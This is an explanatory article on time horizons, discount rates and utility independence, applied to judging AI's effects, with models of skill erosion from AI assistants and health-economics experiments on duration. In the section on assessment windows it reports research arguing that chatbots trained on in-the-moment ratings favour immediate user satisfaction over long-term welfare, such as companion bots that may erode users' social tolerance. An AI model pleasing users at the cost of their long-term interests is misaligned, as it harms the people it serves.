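# Time horizons, discounting and the valuation of harms and benefits caused by AI

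## What a time horizon is and what it means to discount

A time horizon is the span of time over which people describe, experience or judge an outcome. To discount is to give an outcome less weight because it comes later. Economists have studied choices between sooner and later since the nineteenth century, at first to explain why some nations save and invest more than others. The same ideas now matter to anyone who tries to say how good or bad the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are. An AI system can help today and do harm in ten years, or the other way round, and the verdict on it then depends on how far ahead one looks and how much the later years count. (In measurements of AI capability, "time horizon" means the length of task that a system can complete, which is a different thing.)

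### One assistant, several verdicts

Suppose an AI assistant does one hour of a worker's eight-hour day. Output goes up in the first week, but the worker also gets an hour less practice every day and slowly becomes worse at the job.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this situation. In the simplest version, where novices and experts gain equally from the tool, output is S + αu − γu². S is the worker's skill (1 means full skill), u is the share of the work that the AI does, α is what the AI contributes on its own, and γ sets how quickly the benefit of further delegation falls. Skill declines towards 1 − u, closing the gap at a rate of 0.3 a year. With α and γ set to 1 and u to one eighth, output rises by 11% on the first day. It then declines as skill erodes, falls below its original level after about seven years, and settles 1.6% below that level.

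Whether the same assistant is a net benefit depends on the time horizon. Over five years, the worker produces about three extra months' worth of output. After ten years, the worker produces less per day than before the assistant arrived, but there is still a net gain overall. This becomes a net loss in the twenty-seventh year, and over forty years the loss is about two and a half months of output.

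The parameters are illustrative, and the model holds the tool fixed, though AI tools do not usually stay the same for twenty-seven years. If α rose above 1.25, and the worker's use of the tool were adjusted to match, the long-run loss would become a gain.

The early part of this pattern has appeared in a North American hospital system. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff there, after the system had begun using AI to draft radiation plans for cancer patients. In the first months, planning went 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. Then some clinicians grew uneasy, and one senior oncologist said his intuition was "rusting". A dosimetrist, the specialist who designs the plan, had normally drawn up three or four candidates by hand but now often stopped at one or two. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists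 said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

That evidence is mostly self-report, plus an informal exercise in which a couple of staff planned without AI and took longer than they once had. Few studies provide firmer measurements. Budzyń and colleagues found that experienced doctors doing colonoscopies without AI detected adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. In a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin, described in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on later tests than those who learned without it, and their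 productivity gain was not statistically significant. That result concerns learning a new skill rather than losing an existing one. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better with AI but had no advantage, or even a disadvantage, once they lost access. AI assistance plausibly erodes skills, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

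### Delay, duration and assessment window

"Horizon" can refer to three different quantities, and a question that changes one need not change the others.

Delay is the time between now and the moment an outcome begins. If a chatbot gives bad pension advice to someone aged thirty-five, the harm has a delay of about thirty years. Duration is how long an outcome lasts. If an AI system that runs a hospital's appointments fails today, the delay is zero whether the failure lasts an hour or a month.

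An evaluator's assessment window is the period whose consequences they have to, or can, take into account when judging how good or bad an outcome or an AI's output is. The evaluator may be a person or a model. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer at the end of a conversation has a window of a few minutes, plus whatever they can guess about the future. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that the ratings developers use to train chatbots therefore mostly reflect satisfaction in the moment. For example, a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness tonight but may, over a long period, make its user less tolerant of friction with real people. The rater's window includes only the relief. Denton and colleagues base their argument on other researchers' findings and note that current training methods are not the only source of these risks. *AI Assistance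 Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) similarly argues that training AI for immediate helpfulness may undermine users' skills in the long term.

Small changes in wording determine whether a question is about delay, duration or the window. In "How bad would it be if this happened in fifty years?", fifty years is the delay. In "How bad would it be if this went on for fifty years?", it is the duration. In "How bad is this, counting everything over the next fifty years?", it is the window. In the cancer clinics, the delay before staff noticed any loss was a few months, and the researchers' window was a year. The duration of the loss is unknown because it depends on whether the staff ever go back to planning by hand.

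### Utility and gambles

Most effects of AI are uncertain, so a measure of how good or bad they are has to account for risk. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is, scaled so that risky options can be ranked by their expected utility (the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability).

Suppose a manager can buy an AI assistant that is certain to save each worker one hour a day, or a rival product that will save either two hours or nothing. Let saving two hours have a utility of 100 and saving nothing a utility of 0. The utility of saving one hour then depends on what chance of success would make the rival exactly as attractive to the manager as the safe product. If that chance is 60%, one hour has a utility of 60, because 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. If the rival's actual chance of success is 50%, it saves one hour on average, just like the safe product,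 but its expected utility is only 50, so the manager buys the safe one.

The size of the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 0.86 gives the safe product 51.6 and the risky one 43, so the safe one still scores higher. Discounting is also multiplication, so if a longer horizon only multiplies all the utilities by the same number, a discount factor can fully capture its effect. But suppose the manager's answer dropped from 60% to 40% when the question concerned savings that last for decades instead of months. One hour would then have a utility of 40, the risky product would score higher with 50, and no discount factor could reproduce the switch. Decision theorists call the condition that rules out such switches utility independence.

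### The discount factor and the discount rate

Multiplying a later value by the discount factor gives its equivalent present value. The discount rate is a yearly percentage that sets how fast this factor falls. At a rate of 3%, each year of delay divides the factor by 1.03, so one unit of value counts as 0.86 after 5 years, 0.23 after 50 years and about 0.0000004 after 500 years.

The present value of far-off outcomes is extremely sensitive to the discount rate. A unit of value 500 years away counts as 0.007 today at a rate of 1%, roughly 18,000 times as much as at 3%. For a unit five years away, the same change in rate only raises the present value from 0.86 to 0.95.

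The usual formula comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1937 proposed adding up the utility of every period, each multiplied by its own discount factor:

U = Σ D(k) · u(k), where D(k) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^k

Here u(k) is the utility enjoyed k years from now and ρ is the discount rate. Earlier economists had explained impatience by several motives, including the uncertainty of life, the discomfort of waiting and difficulty imagining future wants. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that Samuelson's formula combines all of them into the single number ρ. Only the discounted total matters in the formula, so a steady career and one that swings between triumph and misery are equally good if their totals match.

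If we count all future years and discount them at 10%, adopting the assistant that does one hour in eight is worth about two extra months of output, because the early gains outweigh the long decline. At 3%, adopting it loses a little under two months of output. The break-even rate is about 4.3%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this tool and still disagree about whether to install it, because they use different discount rates.

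An assessment window works like a blunt discount factor, equal to 1 up to the last year that counts and 0 after that. Caosun and Aral convert time horizons into discount rates, giving 33% to a manager who expects to stay for three years and 10% to a worker who plans a ten-year career. In their example, which uses a tool that helps experts more than novices, the manager's policy ends up sending 26% of the work through AI, against 14% under the policy the worker would choose. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its full level under the manager's policy and at 0.86 under the worker's own. The two policies differ because the manager collects the early gains and then leaves, while the worker keeps the lower skill for the rest of a career.

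### Constant and falling rates

Samuelson's formula uses the same rate at every delay, which economists call exponential discounting. In hyperbolic discounting the rate falls as the delay grows. The simplest version has a discount factor of 1 / (1 + kD), where D is the delay in years and k sets how steeply the factor falls at the start.

With k at 0.03, this hyperbolic curve begins almost exactly like the 3% exponential one. After 5 years, a unit of value counts as 0.87 under the hyperbolic curve and 0.86 under the exponential one. After 50 years the figures are 0.40 and 0.23, and after 500 years they are 0.06 and nearly zero. For an effect of AI that lies centuries away, the choice of curve can therefore matter more than the choice of starting rate.

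Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference between two options as they get closer. This is easier to see with a steeper curve, so let k be 1. Suppose a firm must choose between an assistant that will save it 10,000 hours of work at once and a better one that will save 15,000 hours a year later. The early assistant is worth 10,000 and the later one 15,000 / 2 = 7,500, so the firm takes the early one. If both options are five years further off, the early assistant is worth 10,000 / 6, or about 1,667, and the later one 15,000 / 7, or about 2,143, so the firm prefers to wait for the better one. Five years on, it will change its mind and take the early one, even though it has learned nothing new.

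An exponential discounter never changes its ranking in this way, because each further year of delay reduces the value of both options by the same proportion. Even one so impatient that its discount factor halves every year would rank the early assistant first both times, at 10,000 against 7,500 and then at about 313 against 234.

### What people do and what an objective should do

Experiments and surveys can answer the descriptive question of whether people's valuations change with the time horizon. Whether an AI system's objective (the quantity that its developers train or instruct it to increase) should discount is a normative question. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, people may discount heavily and be wrong to do so, and a rule that nobody follows by instinct may still be right for a machine.

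Economists have used Samuelson's discounting formula both to describe how people choose and to prescribe how they should. Samuelson himself claimed neither, and he called the assumption that individuals behave this way "completely arbitrary". According to Frederick and colleagues, the profession adopted the formula largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. It has described people's choices poorly. Frederick and colleagues found in their review that virtually every assumption behind it had failed in at least some situations, and that estimates of people's discount rates varied enormously, sometimes within a single study. They also noted that people who depart from the formula do not regard their choices as mistakes, which weakens the case for using it as a standard for how people should choose.

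The same divide appears in the model of the AI assistant. The manager's discount rate of 33% describes the manager's incentives, and the manager chose the policy that is best at that rate. To call the result a trap, Caosun and Aral have to measure the worker's welfare at the worker's own rate of 10%, which is a judgement about whose horizon ought to count. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings collected at the end of each conversation make a similar judgement, perhaps without noticing, because they give later effects no weight beyond what the raters foresee.

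The same discount rate can reflect different reasons for giving a later outcome less weight. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt that it will happen and the chance that tastes will change. Pure time preference is the narrower practice of giving later welfare less weight only because it is later. One developer may ignore a loss of skill in year twenty because the tool will probably be obsolete by then, while another may ignore it because year twenty is a long way off. Both could use the same rate, but better forecasts could change only the first developer's mind.

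## When the value of an outcome can be separated from its horizon

With a discount factor, an evaluator doesn't have to value the same outcome separately at five, twenty and fifty years. But using one is legitimate only if the evaluator's preferences among gambles have the structure called utility independence. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Preferences over Time*, treat the time horizon as one of two features that greatly influence which way of specifying such preferences is appropriate. The other is when people learn how uncertainties have turned out.

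### The formula and where it comes from

Let u(x, T) be the utility of outcome x at horizon T. Take T to be a delay for now, though the same algebra works for a duration or an assessment window. Utility independence means that if every outcome in a set of gambles has the same horizon, the evaluator ranks the gambles in the same order whatever that horizon is. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, restates Keeney and Raiffa's condition as a claim about the utility function: a change in T can only shift and rescale the utilities. In symbols,

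u(x, T) = f(T) + g(T) · v(x), with g(T) > 0

Here v(x) depends on the outcome alone, g(T) stretches or shrinks the scale, and f(T) moves the whole scale up or down.

To see why, take the best outcome b and the worst outcome w. For any outcome x in between, there is some probability p(x) at which the evaluator is indifferent between getting x for certain and taking a gamble with chance p(x) of b and otherwise w. (For the manager buying an AI assistant, this was the 60%.) Under utility independence, p(x) is the same at every horizon. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, so

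u(x, T) = p(x) · u(b, T) + (1 − p(x)) · u(w, T)

u(x, T) = u(w, T) + [u(b, T) − u(w, T)] · p(x)

This is the formula, with p(x) as v(x), the utility of the worst outcome w as f(T), and the gap in utility between the best outcome b and w as g(T). The gap is positive because b is better than w.

### From the formula to a discount factor

The formula still contains f(T), and a discount factor only multiplies. Removing f(T) takes one more assumption, which is that some neutral outcome n is worth zero at every horizon. For the effects of AI, n could be "the system changes nothing". Putting n into the formula gives

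0 = f(T) + g(T) · v(n), so f(T) = −g(T) · v(n)

and putting that back gives

u(x, T) = g(T) · [v(x) − v(n)]

The zero point of v is arbitrary, so we can set v(n) to 0, which leaves u(x, T) = g(T) · v(x). The unit is arbitrary too, so we can set g(0) to 1. Then v(x) is the utility of the outcome if it happens today, and g(T) is the discount factor.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2011) prove a version of this result for health in *Utility Independence of Multiattribute Utility Theory is Equivalent to Standard Sequence Invariance*. Their neutral outcome is living for zero years, since zero years in pain are no worse than zero years in good health. They derive the standard formula for quality-adjusted life years, which multiplies a factor for the quality of someone's health by a value for how long they live.

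There is not always a neutral outcome. Suppose x is the change in a worker's skill and T is the length of the job. A longer job is worth something even if skill stays the same, so f(T) is not zero. The worker may rank gambles over skill the same way for every job length, but no single multiplier will convert the value of a two-year job into that of a ten-year one.

The derivation does not fix the shape of g, which can fall exponentially or hyperbolically with delay. If T is a duration, g will normally rise, because a benefit that lasts longer is worth more.

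Conversely, anyone who applies a single discount function to utilities implicitly assumes utility independence, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number never changes the ranking of gambles, as the manager's choice between two products showed. If the assumption is false, changing the discount rate will not correct the error, because every rate preserves the ranking.

### A gamble that changes sign

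The separation fails in some cases, as a hypothetical AI system can illustrate. The system has a 50% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of producing a harm of 80, both in units of utility. If the outcome is immediate, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = +10, so an evaluator who accepts any gamble worth more than zero will accept it.

Now suppose the outcome comes after a delay, and the evaluator discounts benefits at 5% a year but harms at 2%. People tend to discount gains faster than losses, according to the review by Frederick and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the gamble's value if the evaluator discounts both at 3%.

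| Delay | Benefit at 5% | Harm at 2% | Value of gamble | Value at 3% for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100.0 | 80.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 5 years | 78.4 | 72.5 | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| 10 years | 61.4 | 65.6 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| 20 years | 37.7 | 53.8 | −8.1 | +5.5 |
| 50 years | 8.7 | 29.7 | −10.5 | +2.3 |

With two discount rates, the gamble's value turns negative at a delay of about 7.7 years, whereas with any single rate it shrinks but stays positive. The probability of the benefit at which the gamble is worth exactly zero also changes, from 44% today to 59% at a delay of twenty years. Under utility independence, this probability would be the same at every delay.

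This kind of failure is easy to miss because it appears only when a gamble mixes benefits with harms, as decisions about whether to deploy an AI system usually do. Questions about outcomes that are certain would not reveal it, since at every delay the evaluator still prefers the benefit to nothing and prefers nothing to the harm. Gambles between two benefits, or between two harms, would not reveal it either, because the evaluator applies a single discount rate within each group.

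A single discount rate can change the ranking of gambles only if it is applied to amounts (money, or hours saved) before they are converted into utility. Abbas warns that people often confuse this with discounting utility. Suppose a risk-averse person's utility from saving h hours is 1 − e^(−h/100). Saving 100 hours for certain has a utility of 0.63, while an even chance of saving 250 hours or nothing has an expected utility of 0.46, so the certain option ranks higher. If the savings are fifty years away and the hours are discounted at 3% a year, the 100 hours count as 22.8 and the 250 as 57.0. The certain option then has a utility of 0.20 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.22, so the gamble ranks higher.

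This happens because discounting shrinks the stakes, and the evaluator is less cautious about small stakes. In Abbas's two-year example with the same type of utility function, the discount factor multiplies the coefficient of risk aversion for the second year. But this effect is in the wrong direction to explain the gamble in the table, because a risk-averse person who accepts a gamble will also accept it with every gain and loss reduced in the same proportion.

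### Adding up good and bad periods

So far each gamble has had one outcome at one date. Many effects of AI are spread over years. Samuelson's formula adds up their discounted utility in every period, but a discount function for single outcomes is not enough to justify this addition.

Suppose a city can choose between two AI systems for controlling traffic, each of which will run for two years. Each year, either system has a 50% chance of working well (utility 10) and a 50% chance of working badly (utility 2). System A always has one good year and one bad year, in an unknown order. System B may have a hidden design flaw, so its two years are either both good or both bad. If we ignore discounting because the period is so short, each system has an expected total utility of 12, so anyone who just adds up the yearly utilities must be indifferent between them.

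Someone who prefers A is correlation averse, meaning they will give up the chance of good periods falling together to avoid the risk of bad periods falling together. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, trace the difference to the order of the calculation. If we first value the risk in each year and then combine the years, we ignore which outcomes occur together, so A and B look the same. If we first combine the years within each possible history and then consider the risk, we see that only B can produce a total of 4.

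Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, put this into a formula by raising the discounted total to a power before averaging over the risk:

U = E[(Σ D(k) · u(k))^(1 − η) / (1 − η)]

E means the average over all possible histories, and η measures correlation aversion. The formula reduces to the expected value of Samuelson's sum if η is 0, and gives more weight to histories in which everything goes badly if η is above 0. When there is no risk, η does not affect how the evaluator ranks streams of outcomes.

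To estimate η, Andersen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 with 413 people chosen to be representative of Danish adults. Participants chose between two options, each of which made payments on two dates up to a year apart. One option always gave a large payment on one date and a small payment on the other. The alternative gave either two large payments or two small ones. Two further sets of choices measured ordinary risk aversion and discounting, which also affect the answers. They estimated η at 0.32, significantly above zero, and so rejected simple addition. Faced with an even chance of two payments of 3,850 kroner or two of 100, a typical participant would give up 1,522 kroner to avoid the risk, and correlation aversion accounted for 612 kroner of that.

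With η at 0.32, system A is worth the same as a guaranteed total of 12, and system B is worth the same as a guaranteed total of 11.0. This evaluator can't add up the values of separate benefits, but still has a discount function for any single delayed benefit, because raising g(T) · v(x) to a power gives another product.

The assumption also affects measured discount rates. When Andersen and colleagues fixed η at zero, the estimated rate dropped from 11.4% to 7.7% a year, although the participants' choices were the same.

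Rohde and Yu's experiment relied on fewer assumptions. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam what immediate sum they would value as much as a lottery that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates. In some lotteries the two payments were always the same, in some they were always different, and in others they were independent. On average, the students valued the lotteries that mixed a high and a low payment about 6 to 8% more than those that repeated the same payment. However, more than a third were neutral, and between 12% and 17% preferred the payments to be high or low together. Correlation aversion is therefore a real tendency on average, but it describes individuals poorly. Both experiments also used modest sums over no more than about a year, so their results may not apply to a flaw in an AI system that lasts for decades.

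### The other meaning of "utility independence"

Some economists use "utility independence" for a different assumption. In Frederick and colleagues' review, it means that people care about their total discounted utility but not about how that utility is spread over time, as in the earlier comparison of a steady career with a turbulent one.

In *Delayed gratification, spread and variation*, Collins uses the term in this sense and gives an example. You have to study on one day of the weekend and can go to the beach on the other. Studying has a utility of 10, the beach has a utility of 20, and utility tomorrow counts 0.8 times as much as utility today. Going to the beach first gives 20 + 8 = 28, and studying first gives 10 + 16 = 26. A discounter should therefore go to the beach first, but many people do the unpleasant task first.

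Neither assumption implies the other. The evaluator who discounts benefits at 5% and harms at 2% may add up the results without caring about their pattern over time, which satisfies the economists' condition but violates Keeney and Raiffa's. Someone who uses one discount function for every outcome but prefers sequences that end well satisfies Keeney and Raiffa's condition but violates the economists'.

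A third assumption, consumption independence, is that how much people enjoy something in one period does not depend on what they have in the others. Loewenstein and Prelec, whose study Frederick and colleagues describe, asked people whether they would rather have a fancy French dinner on the first or third of five weekends. With nothing else planned, 89% chose the third. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, only 51% did. Under consumption independence, adding the same dinner to both plans should have made no difference. Samuelson himself accepted that the wine he drank yesterday could affect his choice between wine and milk today.

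From here on, "utility independence" has only Keeney and Raiffa's meaning.

### Testing the condition when people do not maximise expected utility

Bleichrodt and colleagues point out two problems with the obvious test of utility independence, which is to have people choose between two gambles with the same horizon, change the horizon for both, and see whether their choice changes.

One problem with testing utility independence is that people simplify the choices. If both gambles pay out in twenty years, a participant may ignore the shared delay and compare only what is left. They will then give the same answer at every horizon, and the researcher will conclude that utility independence holds even though the participant never considered the horizon.

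People also often do not weight outcomes by their probabilities. Suppose someone treats a 60% chance as if it were 50%, and is indifferent between one hour saved for certain and a 60% chance of saving two hours. On a scale where saving no time has a utility of 0 and saving two hours has a utility of 100, a researcher who assumes expected utility will record a utility of 60 for the one hour when it should be 50. If people distort probabilities more for distant outcomes than for near ones, the researcher will mistake this difference for a change in utility. In Rohde and Yu's experiment, a majority of students violated even a flexible form of expected utility that allows for correlation aversion.

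Bleichrodt and colleagues replace the direct test with one based on standard sequences, which are series of outcomes equally spaced in utility. In an example with invented answers, a participant considers a coin toss. Heads always gives a large time saving one year from now, and tails gives a smaller one now.

1. The researcher asks how many hours on tails would make up for a reduction in the heads prize from 220 hours to 200, if tails originally paid 10. Say the answer is 20.
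2. The researcher repeats the question with tails starting at 20. Say the answer is 32.
3. With tails starting at 32, the answer is 46.

Each step on tails compensates for exactly the same loss on heads, so the steps from 10 to 20, from 20 to 32 and from 32 to 46 are equal in utility. This is true whatever weight the participant gives to heads, because the weight is the same in every question. Participants are also less tempted to ignore the horizon, because it differs between heads and tails.

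The researcher then moves the tails prize to twenty years from now and adjusts the heads prizes until the step from 10 to 20 is again exactly enough. If the participant answers 32 and 46, the two sequences agree. If the answers are 28 and 35, utility at twenty years has a different shape from utility today, and no single discount factor connects them. Bleichrodt and colleagues call agreement between all such sequences standard sequence invariance. They prove that this invariance is equivalent to utility independence, as long as people rank riskless outcomes in the same order at every horizon and utility varies without gaps. The proof covers expected utility and most of its modern alternatives.

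Errors can accumulate with this method because each answer feeds into the next question, although the simulation studies that Bleichrodt and colleagues cite suggest this is not very serious. A bigger problem for AI is that the proof covers prospect theory, a leading account of how people actually choose under risk, only when all the outcomes are gains. A sequence made up entirely of benefits would also fail to reveal the conflict between the two rates of the evaluator in the table above, which arises only when benefits and harms are both present. The sequence would have to run from harms through zero to benefits to reveal it.

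### Is a violation a mistake?

Expected utility theory does not require utility independence. Abbas derives the maximisation of expected utility from five rules that place no major restriction on the form of the utility function. An evaluator can therefore become more cautious as the horizon lengthens and still be coherent. If there is a good reason for the change, the problem is with the discount factor. Bleichrodt and colleagues draw the same conclusion about health, arguing that if standard sequence invariance is objectionable as a guide to decisions, so is the formula for quality-adjusted life years.

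Correlation aversion is fairly easy to defend. A city can recover from one bad year of traffic, but may reasonably fear a system that fails permanently. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca 2023) gives another reason, linking the aversion to a fear that one's model of the risks is wrong. A wrong model can produce errors in the same direction year after year, so people who distrust their forecasts have grounds to dislike persistent risks.

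Using separate rates for benefits and harms is harder to defend. The evaluator in the table refuses the gamble when its outcome is twenty years away but accepts it when the outcome is seven years away, despite having learned nothing new. This happens even though both rates are constant, so the usual argument that exponential discounting prevents such reversals does not apply.

Changing the starting point can also reverse the verdict, even though the choice is the same. If we measure everything from the worst case, the gamble becomes an even chance of 180 or nothing, and refusing it becomes a certain 80. All the outcomes are now benefits, so the evaluator discounts them all at 5%, and the gamble wins at every delay (33.9 against 30.2 after twenty years). One could seriously argue that the starting point matters morally because causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit, but that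 claim about harm has to be defended separately from the choice of discount rate.

People do not seem to regard discounting gains and losses at different rates as a mistake. Frederick and colleagues report that the gap between the two rates was slightly larger when the same people judged both gains and losses than when separate groups judged one each. If the gap were a mistake, putting the two questions side by side should have reduced it. This does not show that people are right to use different rates.

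A second discount rate is sometimes a forecast about the outcome. An evaluator may count a distant benefit for less because other tools would probably have provided most of it by then, while expecting a harm to be just as bad. The evaluator should then include the smaller benefit in the description of the outcome. If the benefit shrinks by about 3% for each year of delay and the evaluator discounts everything at 2%, the gamble at twenty years is again worth about −8. But the evaluator now expects a benefit of 56 against a harm of 80, and would still refuse the gamble on the day before the outcome.

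## Experiments on how long a bad state lasts

Health economists have run the most direct tests of utility independence between an outcome and its duration, because the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one of their standard tools, depends on it. To calculate QALYs, they multiply the number of years someone spends in a state of health by a weight for that state. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Ten years of back pain with a weight of 0.8 come to 8 QALYs. Health agencies use these totals to compare treatments.

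The weight in this calculation is the same whether the pain lasts one year or forty. Anyone who estimates a lasting harm from AI by judging how bad one year of it is and scaling that up for the duration makes the same assumption.

### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

Researchers find the weight in two main ways. One is the standard gamble, in which a person can either live in the bad state for, say, ten years and then die, or take a treatment that gives ten years of full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The researcher varies p until the person finds the two options equally good, and that p is the weight. The manager's 60% for an AI assistant that saves one hour a day came from the same kind of question.

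The time trade-off involves no risk. The person compares ten years in the bad state with a shorter life of X years in full health, and the researcher varies X. If the person considers eight healthy years as good as ten years in the bad state, the weight is 8/10 = 0.8.

Let W be the weight of the state and V(T) the value of living T healthy years. Under utility independence, T years in the state are worth W · V(T). In the standard gamble both options involve the same T, so

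p · V(T) = W · V(T), and p = W

The answer should therefore be the same at every duration, unless duration changes how people distort probabilities.

In the time trade-off, V(X) = W · V(T), and the V terms do not cancel because X is smaller than T. The score X/T stays constant only under a further condition, constant proportional trade-off: someone who would give up two years out of ten would also give up eight out of forty. *The Validity of QALYs* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) summarises a proof by Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein that if both conditions hold, V(T) must be a power of T. Discounting at a constant rate does not produce a power of T, so a time trade-off score that changes with duration may reflect either a change in W or discounting of future years.

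### Standard gambles over shorter and longer lives

Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested both conditions with 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam. They described two states that resemble common kinds of back pain and rheumatism. In the milder state, a person can still do every task at home and at work, with some difficulty, and often has light to moderate pain. In the worse state, some tasks are impossible and the pain is often moderate to severe. One group of 87 students valued the worse state lasting ten years, and the other group of 85 valued the milder state lasting ten years. Both groups valued both states lasting thirty years, which allowed a comparison between groups.

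Within groups, the standard gamble weight of the milder state fell from 0.90 at ten years to 0.85 at thirty, and that of the worse state fell from 0.70 to 0.68, both statistically significant drops. Between groups, the weights fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and from 0.70 to 0.66, but neither difference was significant. The comparison between groups had only a 45% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, against more than 90% within groups. Students who answer both questions may simply repeat their first answer, but this would shrink the drops within groups, so it can't explain them.

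Only 23 of the 172 students gave exactly the same weight at both durations. Bleichrodt and Johannesson suspected that many of the others had no precise preference, and had let students mark a range of probabilities at which they found it hard to choose. Many gave a single number anyway. Counting only the ranges that students marked themselves, 18% satisfied utility independence. Giving everyone else an artificial range of 0.05 either side of their answer raises this to 76%. But imprecision alone should raise the weight about as often as it lowers it, and 108 students gave a lower weight at thirty years while only 41 gave a higher one.

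*The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar comparison, based on interviews with members of the UK public about mild, moderate and severe osteoarthritis of the hip. One horizon was ten years, and the other was 20, 30, 40 or 50 years, whichever was closest to how long the participant expected to live. In the first phase, 35 people answered at both horizons, and the average standard gamble weight fell from 0.89 to 0.86 for the mild state and from 0.85 to 0.76 for the moderate one. In the second phase, with 101 people, the only significant drop was for the severe state, from 0.44 to 0.36. All six average weights were lower at the longer horizon, but the affected states differed between the two phases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

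Harm is measured as the distance from full health, so these small drops can mean large relative increases in harm. For the milder state in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment, the loss rose from 10% of the value of an equally long healthy life when the state lasted ten years to 15% when it lasted thirty, a relative increase of about 45%. For the worse state, the relative increase was only 8%.

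### What discounting does to the time trade-off

The table shows how a hypothetical person whose preferences satisfy utility independence perfectly would answer time trade-off questions. The bad state's true weight for them is 0.8 at every duration, and they discount future years at 5%.

| Years in the bad state | Discounted value of that many healthy years | 80% of that value | Healthy years worth the same | Raw score |
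|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 19.6 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 23.8 | 0.59 |

The score falls because this person gives up years at the end of life, and the last years of a forty-year life are so far off that they count for little. The person therefore gives up sixteen of them. A single weight and a single discount function explain every answer, but a researcher who divides healthy years by total years would get 0.76 over ten years and 0.59 over forty, and might wrongly conclude that the state becomes harder to bear the longer it lasts.

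Matza and colleagues did not correct for discounting, so their time trade-off results are hard to interpret. In their second phase, the score for moderate osteoarthritis fell from 0.74 at ten years to 0.68 at the life-expectancy horizon, which averaged about forty years. A 2% discount rate would be enough to produce the whole drop. Their standard gamble results are better evidence because discounting cancels out in that method.

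To correct a raw score, a researcher has to measure how the same person discounts. Attema and Brouwer (2011), in *Constantly Proving The Opposite?*, used a method that involves no gambles:

1. The participant imagines fifty years split between full health and back pain, and compares having the healthy period first with having it last.
2. The researcher moves the date of the switch until the two orders are equally good. Someone who does not discount will settle on twenty-five years. Someone who discounts at 5% will settle on about twelve and a half, because those early years count for as much as the other thirty-seven and a half.
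3. The researcher splits each part again in the same way, which gives several points on the curve V(T).
4. The corrected score is V(X)/V(T) instead of X/T.

*The effect of duration and time preference* (Lang, Attema and Lipman, 2023) gives the example of a participant who finds seven healthy years as good as twenty years in a bad state. The raw score for that state is 7/20, or 0.35, but correcting for the participant's discounting raises it to 0.39.

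*On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) reviewed sixteen early tests of constant proportional trade-off. Six did not reject it, six found lower scores at longer durations, one found higher scores and three had mixed results. Only four of the sixteen corrected for discounting, and three of those found no effect of duration. One of the three, *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* (van der Pol and Roux, 2005), compared durations of twenty and fifty years. Correcting for discounting changed its scores by only about 0.03 on average, and constant trade-off held with or without the correction. The fourth study, by Martin and colleagues, found that scores fell with duration even after correction, but its participants were heart patients with an average age of 61, some of whom may not have expected to live as long as the questions assumed.

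Attema and Brouwer's own 2010 experiment went against this pattern. They asked 70 students, 56 of whom gave usable answers, about back pain lasting 14 and 27 years. The corrected score rose from 0.75 to 0.80, so the students treated the longer illness as proportionally less bad. The researchers then reversed the question, fixing the healthy life at 10 or 22 years and asking how many years with back pain would be as good. The corrected score was 0.49 for the shorter life and 0.67 for the longer one. Longer durations again scored higher, but the way the question was asked affected the score more than the duration did.

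To explain the conflicting results, Attema and Brouwer suggested that scores might follow a U-shape, because people with little time left would refuse to give up any of it and people with a long life ahead would refuse to give up more than some fixed number of years. They tested this in 2011 by asking students about ten durations between 1 and 46 years. The average raw scores of the 76 students they analysed varied between 0.72 and 0.81, with no U-shape or other clear trend. The differences were too large to be chance, with or without the correction, but they arose partly because students favoured round numbers such as twenty or thirty healthy years.

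Lang and colleagues asked 151 UK adults to value four states of health and found no difference between ten and twenty years. They also corrected for discounting, though their participants barely discounted on average. A strong dislike of losing years of life also distorts scores, by making them too high. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, therefore measured both tendencies in 150 members of the public.

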